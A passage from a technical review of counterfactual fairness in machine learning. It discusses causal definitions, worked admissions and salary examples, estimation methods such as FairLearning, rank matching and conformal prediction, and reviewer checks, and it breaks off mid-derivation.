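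Three parts of Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument are weaker than the rest. They reject the appeal to perceived race because there is no agreed view of what race is, but a name experiment only requires employers to read the names in a predictable way. They also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, whereas Definition 5 recomputes everything that depends on A. Finally, their argument by elimination seems too quick, because a constructivist can ask how a child would have fared if everyone around her had classed her as white, without presupposing any racial biology.

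But that question is still vague, because it doesn't specify whether the child would have had the same parents, neighbourhood or first name. Each answer lets different variables change, and no dataset can show which answer is correct. Two auditors who choose differently may disagree about whether the same rejection was fair, although neither has made an error. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that modellers write down which conception of race they use, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a random variable. This seems right, and it applies to the admissions example too, where the ten points depend partly on what we decide "belonging to group 0" involves.

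### Should the causes of A count as sensitive too?

Under Lemma 1, a fair predictor can use the causes of A, such as the race of an applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues advised protecting the mother's race as well, because they thought a set of sensitive attributes should typically include the causes of its members, and the causes of those causes. They called this ancestral closure.

Plečko and Bareinboim read the passage as a requirement and object that it is very hard to meet, because an analyst would have to measure every ancestor of race or sex in the causal graph and include it in the model. They also argue that closure rules out any association between A and another variable that comes from a shared cause, although such associations are common in real data. In the COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, race is associated with age and sex. In the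 Adult data, another standard dataset, gender is associated with age and race. Race doesn't cause age, and the data don't include whatever produced the association.

Silva replies that ancestral closure was never a requirement. The passage first says that a fair predictor may use a cause of A that isn't itself in A, then suggests that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should reconsider which attributes they treat as sensitive. Someone who sees nothing wrong with using the cause can leave it unprotected. Silva takes responsibility for the confusing wording, which he added after a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission.

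The text supports Silva, because Definition 5 takes the sensitive attributes as an input and doesn't mention their causes. But associations from shared causes still create a problem for the criterion. Suppose past discrimination made the families of one racial group poorer, and a lender bases its decisions on the wealth of an applicant's parents when the applicant was born. If history caused both race and wealth, and race at birth had no effect on wealth, the lender's rule is counterfactually fair with respect to race. But it may still reject far more applicants from the poorer group. Plečko and Bareinboim raise a similar concern about redlining, in which lenders reject applicants by postcode, which correlates with race.

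Someone who thinks the lender's rule is unfair can treat parental wealth as a second sensitive attribute, or move the imagined change back to before the family became poor. But automatically protecting every cause of a sensitive attribute would go too far. The US states that protect applicants with past convictions presumably don't mean to forbid employers from considering everything that makes convictions more likely, such as leaving school early. It seems necessary to decide separately whether to protect each variable that is associated with A but not affected by it.

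### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

Some effects of A on the decision may be acceptable, such as the effect of sex on admission to Berkeley through the choice of department. To separate this from any preference by the admissions office, let X be the department and write

Ŷ(a, X(a′))

for the decision about someone whom the admissions office treats as having sex a, but who applies to the department they would have chosen with sex a′. With a for women and a′ for men, the effects are

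- natural direct effect: E[Ŷ(a, X(a′))] − E[Ŷ(a′, X(a′))]
- natural indirect effect: E[Ŷ(a, X(a))] − E[Ŷ(a, X(a′))]

The direct effect is the change in admission when the office treats applicants as women but they still apply to the departments they would have chosen as men. The indirect effect is the further change when they apply to the departments they would have chosen as women. The two add up to the total effect of sex on admission.

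Suppose one department admits 60% of men and 55% of women, and another admits 20% of men and 15% of women. Three-quarters of men apply to the first department and three-quarters of women to the second. Assume nothing else influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. The university then admits 50% of men and 25% of women. If women applied to the two departments in the same proportions as men, it would admit 45% of them. The direct effect is therefore minus 5 percentage points, and the indirect effect, through choice of department, is minus 20. Someone who objects only to unequal treatment within departments will object to only 5 of the 25 points.

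A controlled direct effect is the difference between the sexes if everyone applied to the same department. Here it is also minus 5 points in each department, but if only one department discriminated, the effect would depend on which department we picked.

These are averages. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If only the direct path is unfair, the condition for someone with sex a is

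P(Ŷ(a′, X(a)) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, X(a)) = y | X = x, A = a)

For a woman who applied to the second department, the left side changes how the office sees her sex but keeps her in that department. Under Definition 5 her department could change too, so a university whose departments were all impartial might still fail that definition. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness when the chosen paths include every path from A to the decision.

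Which paths are unfair is a matter of judgement. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of sex on admission through choice of department isn't unfair. Kusner and colleagues agree, provided that the choice was under the applicant's control. They suggest that if sex affects admission only through such a choice, it could be considered not a protected attribute at all. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree. They think it is part of what is wrong that fewer women apply to mathematics, and that separating direct from indirect effects has little moral justification.

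A choice isn't fair merely because the applicant made it, and a university may share responsibility for the indirect effect, for instance by giving few places to the departments that women prefer. But the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for deciding what to change. In the invented case, telling admissions officers to ignore sex would remove the direct effect of 5 points but leave the indirect effect of 20.

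The same causal path can be acceptable for one decision and not for another. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, whose results may differ between men and women. An employer can reasonably use the test to hire construction workers but not accountants.

### When one variable carries both fair and unfair effects

The admissions example has only one mediator, the score, but the path to it can be divided. Suppose the university accepts responsibility for the six points that group-1 applicants lose through worse primary schools, but holds the pupils responsible for the four they lose through later subject choices. It then adds six points for group-1 applicants instead of ten. The applicant with 65 reaches 71 and is admitted. Another group-1 applicant, with 62, reaches only 68 and is rejected, although the corrected rule would have admitted her with 72. For group-1 applicants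 who score at least 60 but less than 64, the decision depends on how the university judges those four points.

Matters get harder when unfair effects feed into something otherwise fair. Chiappa and Gillam work through a linear model of this. Without its constants, noise in the outcome and a confounder, and with the coefficients renamed, it is

X₁ = αA + U₁

X₂ = βA + κX₁ + U₂

Ŷ = δA + λX₁ + μX₂

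The direct effect of A on the decision is unfair, and so is its effect on X₁. Its direct effect on X₂ is fair. But X₂ also depends on X₁, so it carries some of the unfairness along. If A goes from 0 to 1, the unfair part of the change in Ŷ is

δ + α(λ + μκ)

The first term is the direct effect. The rest is the unfair effect on X₁, which reaches the decision either directly (λ) or through X₂ (μκ). The remaining effect, μβ, is fair. The decision-maker therefore has to remove from X₂ only ακA, the part of A's effect that came through X₁, and keep the rest of X₂, including the person's own U₂.

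### A pay penalty that cancels for everyone

Totals can conceal a direct penalty even at the level of one person. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that sets salaries according to how well people do their jobs, but whose executive is subconsciously biased in favour of men. Let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, X be performance and Y be salary:

X = −A + U<sub>X</sub>

Y = A + X + U<sub>Y</sub>

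Women perform one unit better on average, and men get one extra unit of salary for being men. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = U<sub>X</sub> + U<sub>Y</sub>, so sex drops out. A woman with U<sub>X</sub> = 2 and U<sub>Y</sub> = 0 shows what has happened:

| | Performance | Extra for being a man | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same person, had she been a man | 1 | 1 | 2 |
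| A man who performs as well as she does | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Her salary would have been the same had she been a man, and this holds for every employee. The interviewers' decisions satisfied Definition 5 only because gains for some people offset losses for others. Here the gains and losses offset each other within each person, so the salaries satisfy even the stricter version of counterfactual fairness. Yet the company pays her one unit less than a man who does the job equally well. Path-specific fairness detects this penalty if the direct path from sex to salary counts as unfair. If the executive treated her as a man while her performance stayed at 2, her salary would rise to 3.

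Silva objects that the example has no predictor. Y is an existing salary, whereas counterfactual fairness was meant for designing a new prediction Ŷ. A designer who wanted to remove every effect of sex from the prediction would choose Ŷ = U<sub>X</sub>. If the result seems wrong because women do perform better, the designer should not have removed that information and should have allowed the path from sex to performance. Ŷ could then be a function of X.

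This is a fair account of the criterion's purpose, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. By the first equation, U<sub>X</sub> equals X + A, so the designer's counterfactually fair prediction adds one unit for men, just as the biased executive does. It differs from the executive's decision only in omitting the random U<sub>Y</sub>.

The corrected admissions rule has the same form, but the ten points it adds for group 1 look like a remedy because the points those applicants lost don't reflect a lower U. In the company, adding a unit for men looks like a penalty on women because we assume that women's better performance is real and should be rewarded. If the performance ratings were biased against men, the same addition would correct them. We can't tell from the equations which is true, so the analyst has to decide whether the path from A to X is acceptable before deciding whether to cancel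 it.

### The but-for test and causal relevance

Courts face a similar question about what to hold fixed. Under the "but-for" test in US discrimination law, they ask whether an employer would have acted differently but for the employee's sex or race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. It compared a man and a woman who are both attracted to men, and reasoned that if the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Alito objected in dissent that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex. The majority held attraction to men fixed, whereas the dissent wanted to hold orientation fixed, and the result depends on that choice. Like counterfactual fairness, the test concerns individuals, and the Court rejected the defence that an employer treats men and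 women equally as groups. But the test concerns what the employer did, which makes it closer to a direct effect than to Definition 5. A woman in the salary example could point to an equally good male colleague, while an applicant rejected under the single-cutoff rule would probably need the separate doctrine of disparate impact. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that an employer may defend a practice under that doctrine as a business necessity. But-for causation is also not always needed, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the federal employment statute also covers cases where sex was a motivating factor alongside others.

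Some decisions seem fair even though they depend on a protected attribute. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) imagines a transport department that predicts applicants' accident rates from their measured driving ability and issues driving licences based on those predictions. Severe visual impairment, a legally protected disability, reduces that ability. An applicant who fails because of poor eyesight would have passed with good eyesight, so the decision violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would call it unfair. Beigang concludes that counterfactual fairness isn't necessary for fairness.

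He suggests that discrimination is wrong when it gives a protected attribute more weight than its relevance justifies. A landlord may turn away an applicant because of her religion, although she has a secure job and good references from previous landlords. He gives too much weight to her religion and too little to evidence of how she has lived. Beigang turns this into a condition that he calls causal relevance fairness:

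α<sub>Ŷ</sub> ≤ α<sub>Y</sub>

Here α<sub>Ŷ</sub> is the effect of the protected attribute on the prediction, for people with the same A and X, and α<sub>Y</sub> is its effect on the actual outcome. The licensing department meets the condition as long as it doesn't exaggerate how much poor eyesight increases accidents. A school violates it by predicting that a student with a learning disability will do terribly when the disability only slightly affects her work. Beigang says the condition amounts to counterfactual fairness if the attribute has no effect on the outcome.

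The licensing case shows that removing every effect of A can be wrong, but not that Beigang's condition is needed, because path-specific fairness could handle the case by permitting the path through driving ability. His condition is attractive because nobody has to decide which paths to permit, but it avoids that decision by accepting the actual outcome without question.

That is a serious problem when the outcome results from injustice. Silva describes a business owner who applies for a loan and whose customers may be prejudiced against her ethnic group. Their prejudice makes the business more likely to fail and the loan more likely to go unpaid, so ethnicity affects Y. Causal relevance fairness allows the lender to count all of that extra risk against her. Silva would rather spread the risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, than leave her to bear it alone. The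 loan and licensing cases have the same causal structure, in which a protected attribute raises a real risk. Beigang's inequality has no term to distinguish a risk produced by other people's prejudice, as in the loan case, from one produced by poor eyesight, as in the licensing case.

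## Estimating a person's counterfactual and training a fair predictor

After choosing the attribute, the imagined change and the permitted paths, an analyst still has to work out what a particular person's features would have been. In the admissions example, this took one line of arithmetic because an applicant's group and score together determine U. Most real records are coarser or noisier, so several values of U fit the same record.

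### When several values of U fit the same file

Suppose the university admits applicants based on exact scores, but an auditor has only their grades. Grade B covers scores from 65 up to 80, and grade C covers 50 up to 65. The auditor wants to know whether a group-1 applicant with a C would have got in as a member of group 0.

1. Abduction: in group 1 the score is 60 + U, so a C means that U is at least −10 and less than 5. The auditor keeps that part of U's normal curve and discards the rest. What remains puts a 64% chance on U being negative and a 36% chance on its being 0 or more.
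2. Action: replace A's equation with A = 0 and leave the distribution of U alone.
3. Prediction: her score becomes 70 + U, which lies between 60 and 75. It reaches the cutoff when U is at least 0, so she would have had a 36% chance of admission.

The single-cutoff rule certainly rejected her, since every C is below 70, so her chance of admission is 0% on the left side of Definition 5 and 36% on the right. Under the corrected rule, which admits everyone whose U is at least 0, her chance is 36% on both sides.

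Using only the average U, about −2.1 here, gives a group-0 score of 67.9 and a rejection, but leaves out the 36% chance. Analysts usually draw many values of U from its distribution, run each one through the equations and count the results. If the distribution has no convenient formula, they can draw the values by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from one value to the next so that it visits likely values more often.

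The procedure also assumes that the two worlds share every background value. Structural causal models make this true by definition, as Park, Yang and Icard (2026) point out in *Counterfactual spaces*, where they develop a theory that lets the worlds share less. The difference matters if U includes luck. Suppose U is the sum of preparation, with a standard deviation of 8, and luck on the day, with a standard deviation of 6. A group-1 applicant who scored 65 would have scored exactly 75 in group 0 with the same luck. If we redraw her luck, as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* does with outside disturbances, her group-0 score has only a 66% chance of reaching 70.

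### Three levels of modelling

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor. Each needs stronger assumptions than the one before and gets more information out of the data.

| Level | What the predictor uses | What the analyst assumes | Group-1 applicant with 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded features that A doesn't affect | Which features A affects | Nothing to use |
| 2 | A latent (unrecorded) variable, known only as a distribution | How A, the latent variable and chance produce the features | Preparation of 3.2, with a standard deviation of 4.8 |
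| 3 | Residuals, the gaps between recorded and expected features | Each feature is an expected value plus an error independent of A | Residual of 5 |

Level 1 is the safest, but sex and race affect so many features that it often leaves few or none.

At level 2, the estimate of the applicant's preparation is lower than 5 because some of those five points were probably luck. Preparation accounts for 64 of the 100 units of variance in U, so the estimate is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. A university with only one score per applicant can't estimate that split from the scores alone, because they show only the total variance. Several tests per applicant would help, because preparation would make an applicant's results similar and luck would not.

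Level 3 avoids the split by using the whole residual of 5. This treats the entire ten-point gap between the groups' averages as an effect of A and assumes that A moves everyone's score by the same amount. If part of the gap isn't an effect of A, level 3 subtracts that part too.

### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues turn levels 2 and 3 into a training procedure called FairLearning. It starts from a causal model and a dataset that gives each person's A, X and outcome Y.

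1. For each person, draw m values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with that A and X.
2. Replace the person's row in the dataset with m copies, one for each drawn value.
3. Train a predictor g on all the copies. Its only inputs are U and any features W that A doesn't affect, and training chooses its parameters θ to make the total error in predicting Y as small as possible.

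With many draws, step 3 approximately minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> E[ℓ(y<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>θ</sub>(U<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>i</sub>)) | x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>]

where n is the number of people and ℓ measures the error of one prediction. For a new person, the analyst again infers U from A and X, and reports the average prediction over its possible values:

Ỹ = E[g<sub>θ</sub>(U, w) | x, a]

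The new person's Y can't help to infer U, because nobody knows it yet.

Taking the average at the end can make an applicant's reported mark depend on her group when the records don't determine U. Suppose the trained predictor gives a final mark of 60 + U. For the group-1 applicant with a C, the average mark is 57.9. In group 0 she would have had the same U but perhaps a different grade. If her U is at least −5, she would have had a B, and the average mark for group-0 applicants with a B is 62.1. Otherwise she would have had a C, for which the group-0 average is 49.6.

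Lemma 1 guarantees fairness for 60 + U, but not for its average given a grade and a group, because A affects the grade. More detailed records should reduce this problem, and it disappears when the records determine U exactly, as they do at level 3.

### The law-school demonstration

The original test of the method used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The Law School Admission Council had collected their college grades, scores on the law-school entrance exam (the LSAT) and average grades in the first year of law school. Kusner and colleagues trained predictors of the first-year grade on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. They believed that race and sex affected every grade and test score in the data, so level 1 had no variables it could use.

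For level 2 they assumed that race, sex and a latent variable, "knowledge", all affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. For level 3 they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and kept the residuals.

| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
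| Fair Add (level 3) | Residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, so larger mistakes count for more. Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full predictor's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher. Predicting the same grade for everyone would trivially satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the comparison doesn't include the error of that prediction, so it doesn't show how much useful information the fair predictors kept. Rosenblatt and Witter later used the same data to compare counterfactual fairness with demographic parity.

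To check the fairness of the full and unaware predictors, Kusner and colleagues fitted the level 2 model to the real students, simulated data from it with the original and the altered race or sex, and compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of the full predictor and, to a lesser extent, the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted model had only a weak link between sex and the test scores.

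This shows only what would follow if the level 2 model were true. Kusner and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that researchers normally assess causal methods by simulation. That is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm works, but a school that wanted to know whether it had treated its applicants fairly would need separate evidence for the model. The plots also compare whole distributions of predictions, so gains for some students could hide losses for others.

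A second example in the same work shows how much a latent variable's name can matter. It uses 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In the model, searches, arrests and the use of force depend on race and a latent variable named "criminality", which also affects whether the man was carrying a weapon. Kusner and colleagues say they don't claim a solid theoretical basis for it. If officers also treated men more harshly for looking poor, the model could attribute some of that harshness to criminality, and a predictor built on it would be labeled fair without being fair.

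### Matching ranks between groups

Later methods estimate the counterfactual features without assuming that A moves everyone by the same amount. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* matches people by rank. A woman with more education than 60% of women receives the education level that exceeds that of 60% of men. The method then finds her salary rank among women with her original education level and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her new education level. It continues along the causal graph until it has adjusted every feature that sex affects, except those the analyst has decided to leave alone.

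In the admissions example, rank matching and residuals give the same result. A score of 65 is at the 69th percentile of group 1, and the 69th percentile of group 0 is 75. The methods would give different results if group membership also compressed the scores, for example if group 1's standard deviation were 5 instead of 10. An applicant with 65 would then be at the 84th percentile, which in group 0 is a score of 80, while the residual method would still give 75.

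Rank matching assumes that a person's rank would be the same in the other group. Plečko and Meinshausen, who proposed the method, acknowledge that nobody can verify this. If the assumption is false, predictions from the adjusted data can be unfair to individuals. They still satisfy demographic parity if the analyst exempted no features and the causal graph is right, because the adjustment gives both groups the same distribution of features. With grades and other coarse features, many people share the same value, so the method must rank them at random within it.

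With several features, no single ranking covers the whole person. Optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving one distribution onto another, can instead pair whole profiles in one group with whole profiles in the other so that the sum of the distances between pairs, usually squared, is as small as possible. For one feature, this gives the same answer as rank matching. But because it ignores the causal graph, it may pair people in ways that make no causal sense when there are several features.

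*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines the two ideas by transporting one feature at a time in the order of the graph. The order can change the estimate. In the paper's simulated example, a person in group 0 has a predicted score of 18.24%, and their score in group 1 would be 61.40% if the first feature affects the second, or 56.34% if the second affects the first.

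They also compared three methods on the law-school data by estimating how much the average predicted chance of an above-median first-year grade would rise if Black students were White. For a predictor that uses race, the estimates were 0.381 with rank matching, 0.373 with ordinary optimal transport and 0.372 with sequential transport. Leaving race out of the predictor roughly halved the estimates, to between 0.18 and 0.19.

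This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All three methods are designed to give Black students the same distribution of features as White students. To the extent that they succeed, the average prediction for the altered Black students must equal the average for actual White students, regardless of which students are matched. The methods could therefore produce the same average but different predictions for an individual student.

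### Generative models and averages over both worlds

Handwritten equations are impractical for a biography or a long medical record. Generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce realistic data, can replace them. One approach uses a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each record into a few latent numbers and rebuild the record from them. An analyst can infer those numbers for a person, change the protected attribute A, and rebuild the record.

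In *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022), the network learns one representation of A and another of the remaining information, and the predictor uses only the second. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues train networks to generate the features affected by A as they would be if A had its other value. They then penalise the predictor during training if its output differs between the actual and the generated features.

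A network can separate A from the rest without reflecting causes. Kusner and colleagues criticise an earlier autoencoder that pushed people with the same X towards the same latent values, whatever their group. U should have the same distribution in both groups overall, but not among people with the same X, so such a model erases a difference it was meant to recover.

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, use both the actual and the counterfactual features. They combine the two with a function that ignores their order, such as the average, and train any predictor on the result together with U. An applicant whose feature is 65 in group 1 and 75 in group 0 gets an average of 70 whichever group they actually belong to. If only some paths are unfair, the method averages the features on those paths and keeps the others at their recorded values.

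They present this as a way to use all the available features, whereas applying Lemma 1 would discard every feature that A affects. The advantage over a predictor built on U is smaller. Given the causal model, U already determines the actual and counterfactual features that A affects, so their average adds no information, though it can present the information in a form that a simple predictor can use.

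Zhou and colleagues average the predictions instead of the features. They prove that if A and X determine U, U is independent of A, and the original predictor is the best possible one, then no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this average. They also bound the effect of errors in the estimated counterfactuals. If the original prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, and the estimated counterfactual features are off by at most ε, then a person's predictions in the two worlds differ by at most Lε. For example, if each point of score changes the predicted chance of finishing a degree by at most three percentage points, and estimated scores are off by at most two points, the two predictions differ by at most six percentage points.

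The original predictor may also be unreliable for the counterfactual people, because they may not resemble anyone in the training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding each counterfactual person to the training data with the same outcome as the corresponding real person.

### Prediction sets that don't change with the attribute

Conformal prediction adds a range to a predicted grade to show how wrong the prediction might be. The analyst measures the predictor's errors on people it wasn't trained on and finds the size that about 90% of those errors don't exceed. The range for a new person includes every grade within that distance of their predicted grade. If the new person comes from the same population, the range contains the true grade at least 90% of the time on average.

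If the prediction depends on group, the range does too. Suppose a predictor gives an applicant a final mark of 65 in group 1 and 75 in group 0, and the permitted error is 8. Her range is 57 to 73 in group 1 and 67 to 83 in group 0. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* instead measures the error of each possible mark as its average distance from the two predictions. With a permitted average of 8, her range is 62 to 78 whichever group she belongs to. The 90% guarantee still holds because the method measures the errors of earlier people in the same way.

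The experiments on the law-school data used a linear causal model, treated race as white or non-white, and repeated the analysis over ten random splits. In the table, disparity is the fraction of the two ranges' combined length that they don't share, so 0 means the ranges are identical.

| Method | Disparity | Average width | Ranges containing the true grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.405 | 2.847 | 89.8% |
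| Combining the ranges for both races | 0 | 3.570 | 94.4% |
| Averaging predictions, as Zhou and colleagues do | 0 | 2.958 | 89.7% |
| Averaging errors | 0 | 3.106 | 90.0% |

Averaging errors removes the disparity without retraining the predictor, but makes the ranges 9% wider. The predictor also stays as unfair as it was. Changing race still moves its predicted grade by 0.723 on average, so a school that admits students on the predicted grade makes no fairer decisions. Averaging the predictions removes the unfairness from both the grade and the range. In this case it also gives narrower ranges, although the mean squared error of the predicted grade rises from 0.758 to 0.828.

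In a harder test, a model chose among 28 professions from the text of a person's biography, with gender as the attribute and a target of 97.5%. Averaging errors reduced the disparity from 0.199 to 0, while the average set size grew from 3.3 to 3.5 professions.

Those zeros depend on perfect counterfactuals. Adding noise to the counterfactuals raised the disparity to 0.029 in the law-school data and 0.109 for the biographies, more than half the disparity without any correction.

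In the same experiments, using averaged features instead of U alone reduced the mean squared error from 0.829 to 0.827 in the law-school data and from 1.112 to 0.832 in a simulation with curved relationships. Every predictor was linear, so the improvement in the simulation probably comes from giving a linear predictor more convenient inputs.

### Decisions that follow one another

Many decisions come in series, and each can affect the next. The treatment a clinic chooses for a patient this week changes her condition next week. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends rank matching to series of decisions like these. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from past results which action to take in each situation.

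The main application is PowerED, a study of 207 patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week for twelve weeks, a program chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor, based on information such as patients' reported pain. If members of one ethnic group tend to report less pain than they feel, the program may give them fewer calls from a counsellor.

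In the first week, the method ranks a woman's pain score among women's scores and gives her the score with the same rank among men. In the second week, it ranks her new score among women who had the same earlier score and the same type of call. It then finds the score with that rank among men who had the same type of call and whose earlier score matches the one it estimated for her as a man. After repeating this for every week, it trains the program on each patient's actual and counterfactual scores together, so that the inputs are the same whichever sex the patient is.

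The researchers measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would change if the attribute changed. They repeated the analysis 50 times, and the table gives the averages.

| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, including the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Attribute left out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Earlier method that assumes additive errors | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
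| Week-by-week rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Rank matching did well for education and ethnicity, but leaving sex out gave fairer results than adjusting for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little to do with reported pain, so errors in the estimated counterfactuals outweighed the benefit of adjusting.

The figures also favour their method, because the patients' true counterfactuals are unknown and the researchers scored every method using their own method's estimates. Their simulations are better evidence because the true counterfactuals were known. Rank matching was fairer than every alternative except choosing actions at random, and it improved as the training data grew from 100 to 2,000 people. However, it earned less reward than the programs that ignored fairness.

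The PowerED data can't show whether fairness leads to a similar loss of benefit for patients. The estimated benefit was between 57.2 and 57.5 for every method except random choice, which scored about 57.0. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which were mostly above 0.5.

Their definition of fairness also doesn't account for earlier discrimination when assessing a later decision, because it compares the patient with herself under another attribute value but with the same past treatments. If a clinic denied her a call from a counsellor in week two because of her ethnicity and her pain got worse, the comparison for week three still assumes she would have missed the call whatever her ethnicity.

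### Software

The R package fairadapt does rank matching along a causal graph that the user supplies. Zuo, Zhou, Fernandes Machado and their co-authors have released code for their methods, as have the researchers who developed the conformal and reinforcement-learning methods. Kusner and colleagues estimated their latent variable with Stan, a general program for drawing values from complicated distributions.

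*CausalFairnessInAction*, which Mahajan presented at a 2025 workshop, describes Amazon's Python package for auditing predictors. The user supplies a causal graph, and the package fits the equations, runs the three steps for each person and compares the two predictions. This takes about ten seconds per person, or one second if the interventions run in parallel. The paper described the public code as forthcoming.

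Its law-school example shows why an auditor should check such output before accepting it. The analysis assumes no confounders and finds that the average predicted grade of White students is 0.978 higher than that of Black students. It also reports that changing a Black student's race would change the prediction by only 0.001, and concludes that the predictor is counterfactually fair. These two numbers can't both be right, because without confounders the individual effects for Black students must average to the gap between the groups.

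Mahajan also writes that linear regression is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it includes the protected attribute. Lemma 3 proves this only for cases like the red-car insurer, where the attribute has no effect on the outcome.

### What a reviewer should check

The most useful test is whether the estimated U still depends on A. If the model assumes they are independent, the estimated U should have the same distribution in every group. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a linear regression on group membership forces the residuals to average zero in each group. In the example where group 1's scores had half the spread of group 0's, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 5 in group 1 and 10 in group 0. A reviewer who saw this should reject the assumption that being in group 1 lowers everyone's score by the same ten points.

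With two attributes, the reviewer should check the average residual for each combination. The law-school equations add the effect of race to the effect of sex, so they assume the same gap between men and women in every racial group. That assumption is wrong if the residuals of Black women average well below zero.

At level 2, where each person has a distribution of U instead of one value, the reviewer can pool the draws within each group and compare the groups' distributions. Kusner and colleagues also point out that at level 3, if A and X determine U and the predictor uses only U, its predictions must satisfy demographic parity. A gap between groups that is too large to be due to chance means that something in the model is false.

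We learn much less when a method passes these tests than when it fails them. Rank matching passes by design, because it makes the groups' distributions agree, but even a method that matched the best applicants in one group with the worst in the other would pass.

Another simple test is to convert a person's features to the other group and back. If a score of 65 in group 1 becomes 75 in group 0, converting it back should give 65. If it gives 68, averaging over the actual and counterfactual versions no longer guarantees the same result from either starting point. The counterfactual features should also be possible. If a model produces a grade above the maximum, it has probably added a fixed amount even though the real effect shrinks near the top of the scale.

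The reviewer should ask how many decisions change in each direction. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reports the share of negative decisions that would become positive and the share of positive decisions that would become negative. Under the single-cutoff rule, 41% of the rejected applicants in group 1 would have been admitted as members of group 0, and 68% of the admitted applicants in group 0 would have been rejected as members of group 1. An average over everyone could hide both figures because the changes go in opposite directions.

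The fairness score also depends on which method estimated the counterfactuals. If the same method is used in training and testing and makes the same mistake in both, the predictor will look fair even if it isn't. The reviewer should therefore ask for a score based on a second method that relies on different assumptions.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the calculation with other plausible causal graphs. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes a method that finds the graphs that fit the data and reports a range for the fairness measure across them. An analyst without such a tool can reverse the arrows she is least sure of and report how many decisions change.

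## Checking what the data cannot settle about one person

Every estimate so far depends on an assumption that no amount of data can confirm. Each applicant belongs to one group, so the university records her score in that group but not the score she would have had in the other. With enough applicants, an analyst can learn how scores are distributed in each group. But she can't learn how to match each score in group 0 with the score the same applicant would have had in group 1, even if her causal graph is correct.

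### Two models that fit the same scores

In the admissions example, group 0's scores are 70 + U and group 1's are 60 + U. A rival model keeps group 0 as it is but gives members of group 1 the score

X = 60 − U

U is normal with mean 0, so −U has the same distribution as U. Group 1's scores still have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the causal graph stays the same. But the two models give different answers for the applicant with A = 1 and X = 65.

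| | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Her U | 5 | −5 |
| Her score, had she been in group 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Single-cutoff rule, as she is | Reject | Reject |
| Single-cutoff rule, in group 0 | Admit | Reject |
| Corrected rule, as she is | Admit | Admit |
| Corrected rule, in group 0 | Admit | Reject |

In the original model, the single-cutoff rule treats her unfairly and the corrected rule doesn't. In the rival model it is the other way round.

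The corrected rule does just as badly for everyone else. In the rival model, the corrected score X + 10A is 70 + U in group 0 and 70 − U in group 1, so changing anyone's group reverses the decision about them unless their U is 0. In both cases, the university would see that it admits half of each group.

The rival model is enough to prove that the data don't determine the answer, but few people would believe it about a real university, since it means that whatever helps a person in group 0 hurts them equally in group 1. Milder alternatives, in which a person's strengths carry over only partly from one group to the other, are much harder to dismiss.

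### How much depends on ρ

Silva describes a family of such models. Let X<sub>0</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> be the scores the same person would have in group 0 and group 1, and suppose they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. An analyst can learn both means and both standard deviations from the data, but not ρ. The original model has ρ = 1 and the rival has ρ = −1.

For the applicant with 65, the group-0 score is then normal with

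mean 70 + 5ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²)

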